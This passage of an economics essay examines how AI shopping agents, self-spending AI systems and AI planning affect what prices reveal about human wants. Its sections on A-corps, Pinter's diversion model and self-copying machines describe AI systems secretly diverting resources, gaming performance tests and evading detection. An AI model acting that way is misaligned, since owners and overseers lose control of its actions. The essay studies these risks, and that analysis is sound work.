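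Agents in the mock shop sometimes passed over a cheaper item that was otherwise identical to the alternatives. They explained that the saving was too small to matter, or that the low price might be a display error or a temporary discount. Later models did better on tasks like this, where one choice was clearly best.

Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version of itself during the study, so the researchers could offer the same products to both. The best-selling brand changed for both office lamps and toilet paper, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview version slightly avoided products in the top row, while its replacement favored them.

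In Hayek's example, tin users didn't need to know whether the price had risen because of a new use or the loss of a mine, since tin had become scarcer either way. But a lamp maker might hire more workers because a model update led AI agents to order more lamps, even though neither people's wants nor the supply of lamps had changed. The update also undermines the assumption that each buyer is too small to move the price, because a company that updates an assistant shared by ten thousand households changes all their orders on the same day. An observer couldn't detect this from the market price alone, but could if they knew which model placed each order, because sales would jump on the release date only among that model's users.

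### Sellers who write for agents

If agents respond to the wording of a listing, sellers will learn which wording increases sales. In another ACES test, an AI system rewrote one product's description under instructions not to invent features. About three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but some had a large one. A mousepad's old and new descriptions were both accurate, yet the new one raised the mousepad's share of purchases by 22 percentage points among GPT-4.1 agents and by only about 5 among Claude agents.

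Sellers can take the benefit as a higher price instead. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. For each of six kinds of added sentence, the models chose the product at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase that canceled the sentence's effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. An observer who saw the headphones sell at $120 might conclude that people had come to want them more.

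Part of that premium could be legitimate, since a true statement that 10,000 people bought the headphones is information. But some of the sentences added no information. For example, two listings differed only in that one said 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said 1 out of 10 returns it.

People respond to such things too, so the question is whether agents respond more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared 17 models with 30 people who chose between the same pairs of products. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points:

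| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5 | 62 | 47 | 81 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 | 12 |
| Promotional sentence | 10 | 13 | 37 | 9 |

With so few people, only the promotional sentence had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Their weak average responses don't prove that they shopped well. Some may have cared a lot about ratings and others about color, differences that partly cancel in an average. That variety is useful in a market because Hadfield and Koh's argument depends on independent errors, and the errors of thirty people with different quirks are closer to independent than those of thirty copies of one model.

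The agents' choices also revealed little about how strongly they valued anything. When two products had the same rating, Llama 4 Maverick nearly always bought the cheaper one. In a separate test, small price differences changed several models' choices, and much larger differences had little additional effect. If an agent picks the cheaper of two kettles whether it saves $1 or $20, its purchases don't show what its user would have paid for the better one.

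### Do newer models shop better?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and later tests suggest that the preference for prominent positions has weakened. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel about 4 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with an advantage of about 26 points for first place.

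*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more products than people did and were less likely to skip one because it was low on the page. Some agents, unlike people, neglected the middle of the list, but all of these did so less when set to reason for longer. Two households with the same assistant might therefore get different purchases because one pays for more computation.

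Popularity claims remain a problem. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, but claims that a product had sold more than 50,000 units cut shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all the models it tested. Sellers can easily make such claims, and the song experiment suggests that even true claims can turn early luck into lasting demand.

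Other mistakes depend on what the user asks for. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, in which Wadi and Ma made eight models request each fact about a coffee product separately. In some sessions each request carried an imaginary cost of $10. The models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in the following shares of sessions:

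| User's goal | Free to inspect | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per unit of weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and reading a label cost $10, models often never checked how much coffee was in the package. No real assistant charges that fee, and a shopper facing it would be right to read fewer labels. But computation also costs money, and an assistant that limits it to save money may skip the same check. Its users would then look indifferent to package size because their agent hadn't checked it.

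### What agents can do better

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with shoppers who know nearly everything. Real shoppers misread labels, give up searching and don't always know what they want, so some of an agent's errors come from its user's vagueness. Rothschild thinks agents may be especially good at helping people work out what they want, which would make purchases made with an agent's help better evidence of preferences than purchases made without it.

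Clearly stating what the user wants already has a large effect on agents' choices. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of sales pitches nearly disappeared. One sentence wouldn't do that for most human shoppers. But the agents gave too much weight to whatever the user mentioned, letting it dominate the choice. An agent told about a tight budget largely ignored ratings.

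Instructions like these could change prices throughout a market. In ACES, for a product with a small share of sales, adding an instruction to ignore position and prioritize price raised GPT-4.1's elasticity of demand from about 1.6 to 9.2. By the markup formula, a seller whose good costs $6 to make would cut its price from about $16 to $6.73 if it faced only such agents, even though the buyers wanted the good exactly as much as before. With the ordinary instructions, part of the $16 would reflect the default that a software company had chosen for people who never said how much they cared about price.

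Agents can also push prices down by searching more, because sellers have to compete for buyers who compare every offer. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the bad purchases.

The single firm that charged $8 for a good costing $3 shows how this could happen. Its five buyers would pay up to $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Suppose the agents for the first two buyers underestimate how much their users value the good and refuse to pay more than $7. The firm would now make a profit of $8 by charging $7 and $9 by charging $6, so it charges $6 and sells three units. The buyers' total gain rises from $2 to $6. The mistakes make the market work better, but an observer who learned what each agent was willing to pay would think nobody valued the good at more than $7.

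### How sellers' prices respond

An accurate AI agent won't always lower prices, or even help its user. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform carries two of them, and the agent can also find the third elsewhere. Shoppers who compare two products themselves give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. The agent ranks products by each shopper's true preferences, and either shows the shopper the best two or picks the best one for the shopper to approve.

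A seller whose product becomes visible to more shoppers may not cut its price to win them over, because it has to offer everyone the same price. Suppose the AI system shows the middle-quality product to 70 shoppers who would pay up to $10 and 30 who would pay up to $6, and the product costs nothing to make. The seller earns $700 at $10 but only $600 at $6, so it charges $10 and gives up the 30 shoppers. Guo and colleagues find that a shortlist can raise both products' prices for this reason when the platform carries the high- and middle-quality products, but lowers both prices when the platform carries the high- and low-quality products.

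Even when those prices fall, some shoppers lose. Suppose the best product is worth $100 to a shopper and costs $60, and the only alternative on the platform is much worse. The shopper buys the best one and gains $40. An AI system then adds a middle product, worth $70 and priced at $35, to the shortlist, and competition cuts the best product's price to $58. The best product would now leave the shopper $42 better off, and the AI system correctly ranks it first. But next to a $35 product, its higher price draws the shopper's attention, and the shopper switches to the middle product, gaining only $35. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. In their model, shoppers as a group still gain when this happens. The sale would suggest that this shopper prefers the middle product, contrary to the AI system's correct ranking.

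Letting the agent choose avoids that mistake but can also raise prices. When shoppers give quality too little weight, sellers can't charge as much for better products, and an agent that weighs quality fully removes that limit. Part of the resulting price increase is better evidence of what shoppers want than the old price was, because it reflects quality they valued but had overlooked. These results come from a theory that assumes the AI system makes no mistakes about its users, so the errors seen in ACES would be additional.

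### How much agents actually buy

So far, people seem to use AI much more for advice than for purchases. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January 2026 and found that at most 11 percent would let AI make a purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. IT-Online reports that in the same survey, 31 percent would let AI narrow the choices for household supplies and 28 percent for personal electronics. These figures reflect what people say they would accept, and some who would let an agent buy for them may never have used one.

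Shoppers' use of AI to research products is growing fast from a low starting point. Guo and colleagues cite Adobe's estimate that visits to American retail websites from generative AI tools were 693 percent higher in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Why AI Shopping Is Still Just a Smarter Search Bar* reports that a third of consumers who have tried AI to find products have given up their earlier methods entirely.

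AI agents are also gaining the ability to make purchases. Amazon's Buy for Me service buys from other merchants at the customer's request, and tens of millions of products are eligible. Meta's Muse can also buy things once the user approves. But the number of eligible products is a poor guide to the number agents buy, and the surveys and traffic figures don't measure completed orders.

In the market of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.25, if agents placed a tenth of the orders and the other buyers made no errors, the agents would typically move the price by about 50 cents instead of $5. Counting only those orders would understate the agents' influence. If another quarter of buyers ordered whatever an assistant recommended, the typical error would rise to about $1.75, but the store would record a human buyer for each of those extra purchases.

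## Whose wants do prices express if AI systems earn and spend for themselves?

A shopping agent that misjudges its user still spends the user's money on the user's behalf. An AI system that spent money on its own goals would affect prices differently, because they would then reflect more than human wants, even in a market without mistakes.

Whose wants prices express depends largely on who controls what AI systems earn. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI as labor-like in production, because it does work that people would otherwise do, but capital-like in ownership, because people can own and accumulate it. A human bookkeeper spends wages on rent and food, while an AI bookkeeper's earnings go to the firm that owns it. If the firm spends some of them on electricity, it does so to sell more bookkeeping, so its demand for electricity comes from clients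 who want their accounts done and owners who want an income. As long as AI systems are property in this sense, prices still express human wants, though someone who owns ten thousand AI bookkeepers has a great deal of influence over those prices.

A system that kept its earnings and chose what to buy would add its own goals to demand. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes such systems, in which AI agents hold their own cryptographic wallets, own assets, and have identities independent of any human operator. The experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) suggest that such agents might trade without instructions. The agents in those experiments had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. They produced things of value, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities without being told to pursue economic goals. But the experimenters had built the scarcity into the agents'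 world, so this is weak evidence about what agents would do elsewhere.

Legal ownership doesn't always show whose wants a company's spending reflects. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that people own and AI systems control. An owner has no reason to let the AI system use the company's assets for its own private goals, but can't stop this without noticing it. If the company rents a thousand extra processors, the owner may not be able to tell whether it needed them to serve its customers.

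### Food and computing

Suppose an economy has 100 units of food and 100 units of computing, and total spending is always 100. People spend 80 percent of their money on food and the rest on computing. AI systems spend 10 percent on food, perhaps to burn crops for electricity, and 90 percent on computing. If AI systems do half of all the spending, people spend 40 on food and AI systems spend 5, so each unit of food sells for 0.45 and people get about 89 units.

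| AI share of spending | Price of food | Price of computing | Food people get | Computing people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 89 | 18 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 47 | 2 |

Human tastes are the same in every row. People are getting less than half as much food as before, but an observer who used the price of food to measure how much they want it would think they had nearly lost interest.

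The observer couldn't discover the cause from prices. The price would also be 0.17 if people owned all the AI systems and had come to prefer computing, spending only 17 percent of their money on food. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would need to know who decided how to spend the money.

Fixed supplies protect people somewhat in this example, since food gets cheaper as their spending falls. If the same land and electricity could instead produce a unit of either good, for a total of 200 units, both goods would sell for 0.50, and producers would make each in proportion to what buyers spend on it. With no AI spending, they would make 160 units of food, all for people. If AI systems did 90 percent of the spending, producers would make 34 units of food, and people would get only 16 of them.

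Growth could make up for that. If the economy became ten times as productive while people's share of spending fell to 10 percent, they could still buy what they bought before. They would be no poorer, but they would have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence in this way without any AI system seizing power. They apply the argument to culture and government too, but the economic part runs roughly as follows:

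1. The economy serves people because people do most of the buying and much of the work. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American output, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.
2. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work.
3. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may replace human thinking at both levels.
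4. Competition pushes firms to make the switch. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, and they don't owe it a minimum wage or pay social security contributions for it. People who expect AI to take over a job also stop training for it, which makes AI more necessary.
5. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households therefore lose most of their spending power. Meanwhile, AI systems make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and purchases, and command more of the economy's resources.
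6. Production follows spending and decisions, so it drifts away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people may live as well as they do today, or better, but most economic activity serves AI operations. In the second, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers stop maintaining what people need to survive because doing so is no longer profitable.

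The fifth premise combines two claims, and the first doesn't imply the second. If wages disappear, households that live on wages lose their spending power, but AI systems gain it only if they keep the money or control how others spend it. The American figures don't show that AI systems would do either. The 70 percent is a share of what the country buys, the 60 percent is a share of what it earns, and most of the income that doesn't go to labor already goes to people who own things. But Kulveit and colleagues say owners might lose control because AI work may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee, and because some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

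### Owners, taxes and transfers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since firms can quickly build more computers. If the wages stay high, governments can tax more than half of them and give the money to people. According to the essay, there is also no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital, since an investor can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds.

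This reply works only if the AI system is making the money for the investor. The essay grants that misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its owners intended, would change the conclusion. It also describes how people might give up control without being deceived. They might come to accept AI systems spending resources on projects of no human value, and those who objected might use AI less and so own a shrinking share of the economy. Even so, the essay's guess is that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

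Such a concentration would also make prices a poor guide to what people in general want. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares US inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for ownership of public stock. If income came from shares instead of work, the wants of people without shares would hardly affect prices.

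Growiec and colleagues conclude that redistribution would have to include the income from physical capital, such as computers and robots, because AI software can't produce anything without that capital, which would become the scarce input. A government could tax this income and pay everyone a basic income, or give everyone a stake in the capital itself. Growiec and colleagues also point out that, for a country's residents, capital owned by AI systems is just like capital owned by foreigners, because its income goes to someone else. Suppose capital earns 100 and the government taxes only the human owners' share, at 40 percent. If AI systems own 30 percent of the capital, the tax raises 28. If they own 90 percent, it raises 4, and the government has to tax the AI systems too or give up on a meaningful basic income.

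Without such policies, owners' spending may not fully replace what workers used to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate without considering that each firm's workers are also the other firms' customers. Suppose AI does a $100 job for $20, saving the owners $80. The displaced workers make up 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere, and they would have spent 80 percent of the remaining $70, or $56, on these firms' products. To replace that spending, owners would have to spend 70 percent of their savings on the same products. The paper finds that owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it for plausible values.

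This need not limit how far automation can go, because firms need customers but those customers don't have to be people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand, and describes a well-functioning economy in which machines produce solely for machines. His framework treats humans and machines alike as entities that use up resources and supply services. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In the food and computing example, total spending is still 100 when people do only a tenth of it.

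Transfers also depend on governments wanting to make them. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text a language model processes), compares a state that lives off AI revenue to one that lives off oil and has little need for its citizens' work. It recommends introducing the tax before governments lose their incentive to provide for people. The paper overstates its case when it says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway better illustrates the advice on timing, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has used the revenue for its citizens.

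### Machines that copy themselves

People could lose control of production even if they owned everything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity and want only consumer goods. Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after a round of production. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, but the machine's software determines what it makes. The first *h* units of output go to building new machines, and the rest become consumer goods. Every new machine runs a copy of the same software.

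The efficient value of *h* is 1, so that each machine replaces itself once. If a machine gets enough electricity for 3 units of output, the efficient software makes one machine and 2 units of consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates software with *h* = 1.01. If nothing stops the faulty machines from multiplying, after 500 rounds there are about 145 of them for each one at the start.

If buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, prices can stop faulty machines from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for faulty machines, so a firm that has one earns less by running it and gives it less electricity. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, faulty ones sell for the same price as the others, get the same electricity and take over.

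Ely and Szentes were most interested in the case in between, in which buyers see how many machines each machine made, give or take a random error of at most *a*. A reading above 1 + *a* can come only from faulty software. Even if buyers scrap every machine that comes from a firm with such a reading, the number of faulty machines multiplies each round by at least

*h* × (probability that the reading is no higher than 1 + *a*).

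Let *a* be 0.1, and suppose that errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Software with *h* = 1.05 is detected 12.5 percent of the time, so its numbers can multiply by as little as 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 a round, in which case it dies out. Software with *h* = 1.01 is detected only 0.5 percent of the time, so its numbers multiply by at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 a round. Halving the amount by which *h* exceeds 1 halves the advantage in copying but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault always spreads, however precise the readings are.

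In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines. They multiply until each one's share of the fixed electricity supply is just enough for it to replace itself, and human consumption falls to zero. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, which correctly reflects that another machine is worth nothing to anyone. The economy still makes nothing else, because the people with money no longer control what it makes.

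This result requires machines to pass on their own software without anyone checking it against an original. If a factory loaded every new machine from an approved master copy, a fault would last for one generation. Engineers can check that two files match without understanding either one. This check fails when AI systems help train new and different systems, because there is no original to compare. Ely and Szentes give AI training as a present-day example of what they have in mind. *The Selfish Machine* similarly distinguishes selection by people who look ahead, which needn't favor selfish AI, from unsupervised self-copying, which could be dangerous.

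Selection can also favor machines that help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from the fact that copies of an AI system share software and hardware, so one fault can disable most of them at once. People may then restore the systems that have been useful to them. Suppose a selfish type grows by 20 percent a year and a helpful type by 10 percent, except that in every tenth year a fault leaves only a tenth of the selfish copies and, after people restore some, half of the helpful ones. Over ten years, the selfish type shrinks by about half and the helpful type grows by 18 percent.

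If the selfish type learns to repair itself equally well, it grows by 158 percent over the same period, and helping people is no longer an advantage. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage also disappears if people can't tell which systems helped them. Each person has a reason to leave the work of identifying those systems to others. Customers' money can act like repairs by giving useful systems resources to grow. But it loses its influence if AI systems can support themselves by earning money from one another.

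### Can prices discipline AI systems?

An AI system can spend resources on its own goals without owning anything, by diverting some of the computing power its owner has given it for work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices restrain this.

In Pinter's model, people own all the firms, and each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as gaming a test of its performance. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent maximizes

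*m* × (profit from useful work) + (score from the unauthorized task),

where *m* is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before.

Prices limit diversion by raising the return on useful AI work as agents divert more. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor and the scarcity of useful AI work both make another unit of it more profitable. In Pinter's main numerical example, the return on another unit of useful capacity rises from 0.20 when agents divert nothing to 0.35 when they divert half, while the reward for diverting another unit falls from 0.23 to 0.04. With no other risk in the model, agents would stop after diverting about 1.4 percent of capacity.

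Pinter then assumes that diversion can harm everyone, as when an agent at one firm breaks into systems that others rely on. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a shared disaster becomes, and in the example it destroys 99 percent of output. Because the disaster wipes out profits but not the agent's test score, a higher chance of disaster makes useful work less attractive to the agent relative to gaming the test.

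This can produce three different outcomes from the same starting conditions:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Return on useful work, ignoring the risk | Return after allowing for the risk | Expected output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 87% | 99% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In each row, the return after allowing for the risk equals the agent's reward for diverting a little more, so no agent has a reason to change. Agents divert little when they expect little diversion, because profits look safe, and divert a lot when they expect a lot, because profits look likely to be lost anyway. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations moves agents away from it.

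Price discipline is strongest in the last row, where useful AI work earns five times as much as in the first, but the risk cancels its effect. An allocating system that saw only the 1.02 might conclude that people badly wanted more AI capacity, and agents would divert part of any capacity it added. Investors in Pinter's model make a milder version of this mistake, because each ignores how their own investment affects wages and the common risk. In one single-industry example, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, they can also install too little, because extra AI capacity at a device maker can make software scarcer and more valuable, which draws the software firm's agent back to useful work.

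The feedback from risk depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts profits more than it hurts the agent's score. If both fell by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, though diversion would still endanger everyone. Developers could therefore weaken the feedback by tying an agent's rewards to how its work turns out later. Price discipline also requires an agent that cares about profit. It works partly through the wages of people whose labor AI makes more productive, so it would weaken if AI replaced those people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

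Pinter chose the numbers behind the three outcomes to show what is possible. He also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion. This is somewhat reassuring, but the values are AI models' guesses about how AI systems misbehave, and the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses.

### Efficient for whom?

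The first welfare theorem doesn't specify whose gains and losses count in judging whether a market outcome is Pareto efficient, because economists took it for granted that people count and machines don't. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem so that this has to be made explicit.

Perrier gives every AI system one of four statuses. A tool has no welfare, and technology determines what it does. A delegate chooses on behalf of someone else, and only that person's welfare counts. An "agent" counts in its own right because it runs its own economic affairs, and a "welfare subject" counts because it may be conscious or able to suffer. The market outcome is then efficient for everyone who counts if seven conditions hold:

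1. Society settles who counts before trading begins.
2. Every right that affects people's control over their own lives has a price, an assigned owner or legal protection.
3. Delegates choose what their principals would choose, or a charge for the difference corrects their choices.
4. Nobody manipulates another's beliefs or tastes without paying for it or facing regulation.
5. Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability, and prices reflect them.
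6. Nobody can move prices alone, and everyone who counts chooses the best they can afford.
7. Everyone who counts would always prefer some slightly different bundle to the one they have, and small changes in a bundle never cause a jump in welfare.

When these conditions hold, the original proof works almost unchanged. Shopping agents that misread their users break the third condition, and sellers who create demand by trickery break the fourth. Perrier's example for the fifth is a market where AI can forge certificates so well that real and fake ones sell at the same price. When a condition fails, the outcome might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

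The first condition has no counterpart in the ordinary theorem, and it can change whether a market outcome is efficient. When AI systems do 90 percent of the spending in the food and computing example, they buy about 53 units of food and burn them. Prices and purchases are the same whether or not the systems count. If the systems count, the outcome is efficient, because giving that food to people would make the systems worse off. If they don't, it is extremely wasteful, because giving the food to people would help them and harm nobody who counts.

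AI systems' purchases can't show whether anything is good or bad for those systems, since a system could outbid people for electricity either way. Perrier takes no position on whether any current system has welfare, and notes that a system can be strategically powerful without counting. The "agent" status is therefore puzzling, because it lets a system count on the grounds that it directs itself. A society that granted this status freely would be treating success in business as evidence of welfare.

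Uncertainty about consciousness is hard to fit into this framework. A second paper by Perrier (2026), also in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives each system a weight between 0 and 1. The paper concerns the theorem that redistribution followed by trade can reach any efficient outcome. The weight measures status, unlike the welfare weights that analysts apply to people's incomes, and any weight above zero brings a system fully into the comparison. If a government gave a system a weight of 0.01 because it thought there was a small chance that the system could suffer, a change that helped a million people and slightly hurt the system would no longer count as an improvement.

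Adding up gains and losses would avoid giving every system a veto, but the result would depend on how many systems there are. A system that split itself into a thousand copies might have a thousand times the claim on resources, and in an auction with equal budgets it would receive a thousand budgets. Perrier concludes that institutions would need a rule for what counts as the same system before they could make such comparisons.

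## Could an AI planner learn what people want without prices?

Prices leave out the harm from pollution, give more weight to the rich and reflect the mistakes of shopping software, so a planner might look for another way to learn what people want. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any planner could find one, and AI has revived the argument.

### The calculation debate

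The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, which argued that socialist planners would have no way to value the means of production, such as land, machines and steel. People could still trade consumer goods for money, but the state would own everything used to make them. Since nobody would buy or sell these inputs, they would have no meaningful prices. Suppose planners can build a bridge from 1,000 tons of steel or 300 tons of aluminum. Engineers can confirm that both bridges would stand, but not which one would leave people with less of the other things they want, because that depends on everything else the two metals could have been used to make.

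*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts that Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange proposed to find them by trial and error. In the five-buyer market, the board would raise the price whenever more than three people asked for the three units and cut it whenever a unit was left over. The price would end up between $4 and $6, as it does in the market. Factory managers could respond to an announced price for steel as the buyers do here. Lange's plan removed private owners but kept prices, and people would still show what they wanted by spending money in shops.

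Lange later thought a computer could skip the trials. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay that argues against the idea, quotes Lange's description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Governments hardly tested Lange's idea. The Soviet authorities balked at the cost of a national computer network that Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962, and a coup in 1973 ended a Chilean attempt that relied on telex machines.

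Hayek objected that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. His objection applies to Lange's board with or without computers. Some of that knowledge is also hard to put into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind tacit knowledge. In a hypothetical example from the Cosmos Institute essay, a bank manager senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She has noticed his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, but she couldn't list these things for a planner.

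Hayek granted that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably reach the same solution as a market. But even this mind would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting how much that resource mattered for everything else, and consult those numbers whenever something changed. These numbers are shadow prices. So a planner might do without markets, but it would still need something like prices, and the dispute is over where they could come from.

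### Two readings of Hayek

On one reading of Hayek, planners face too much information, because nobody could collect millions of local facts and work through them before they went out of date. If that is the whole problem, better computers solve it. A planner who knows the five buyers' limits only has to sort them and serve the top three. Planning a whole economy is also a calculation, though a vastly larger one, because making one product uses up others.

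AI has already removed much of this obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that by 2025 models could take in hundreds of pages at once, in some cases a couple of thousand, and could look up more when needed. Models also learn skills that people can't explain. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. An AI planner might even improve on prices in one respect. The price of tin doesn't show why tin became scarce, but a planner in touch with the mine would know whether to expect the shortage to last a week or ten years.

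The other reading is that the facts don't exist until people compete and choose. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) remarked that if anyone knew everything that economic theory takes as given, competition would be a very wasteful way to adjust to those facts. There is no point in holding a race if everybody knows who will win. He defended competition as a way of finding facts that nobody would otherwise know, or at least use.

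The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman as an example. Sony's research kept finding that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. The Institute argues that no planner could have collected the demand for Walkmans in 1978, because the product helped to create it. The story shows that surveys can miss a want, but not how often they do, because people rarely tell stories about products that market research correctly rejected.

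It also doesn't show that the entrepreneur has to be human. An AI system could guess at a new product, make a few thousand and see who buys them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop made no profit and the model made some absurd choices, but they can imagine a later version doing much better. Even that version would have to test its guesses by selling the products. If it gave them away, it would learn only that people accept free things. The second reading therefore allows for AI entrepreneurs, perhaps very large ones, but not for a planner that never makes people choose between one thing and another.

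Some people in the AI industry agree with Hayek. Cafe Hayek (2026), an economics blog, quotes the company Thinking Machines as saying that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private. Sensors and fast networks can collect much of the knowledge that is local or fleeting, and self-driving cars suggest that machines can learn tacit knowledge too. Privacy is the strongest of the four reasons, because people can decide what to reveal.

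### When headquarters can learn what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to firms if the first reading is right. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. No contract can spell out in advance the effort a manager should put into learning what the neighborhood likes, so managers make that effort only if they expect to keep enough of what it earns. How much they keep depends on who owns the assets, such as the ovens.

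In the version with two cafés, each manager's reward has three parts:

- a third of what the effort adds when everyone works together
- a sixth of what it adds when only that manager and headquarters do
- half of what it adds when the manager works alone.

The first part is the same whoever owns the ovens, so we can leave it out. Suppose the effort adds $60 when the manager and headquarters use one café's oven, and $12 when the manager works alone. A manager who owns the oven then gets 60/6 + 12/2 = $16. If headquarters owns both ovens, the manager can earn nothing alone, but headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. If coordination doubles the value of the effort, the manager gets 120/6 = $20 and works harder than a manager who owns the oven would.

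In general, let *g* be the number by which coordination multiplies the value of effort, and *s* the share of that value a manager could produce alone (here 0.2). Central ownership is better whenever

*g* > 1 + 3*s*.

This reasoning fails in Hayek's world because only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters may own the second café's oven but can't use it well without the second manager, so coordination adds nothing when headquarters works with the first manager alone. The first manager's $20 then falls to $10, which is less than the $16 from local ownership, however large *g* is. AI reverses the result if it turns what managers know into data that headquarters can own.

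AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle *K*, central ownership is better if

*g* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *s*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with *s* = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle them all.

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s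 to over 40 percent. Across industries, firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

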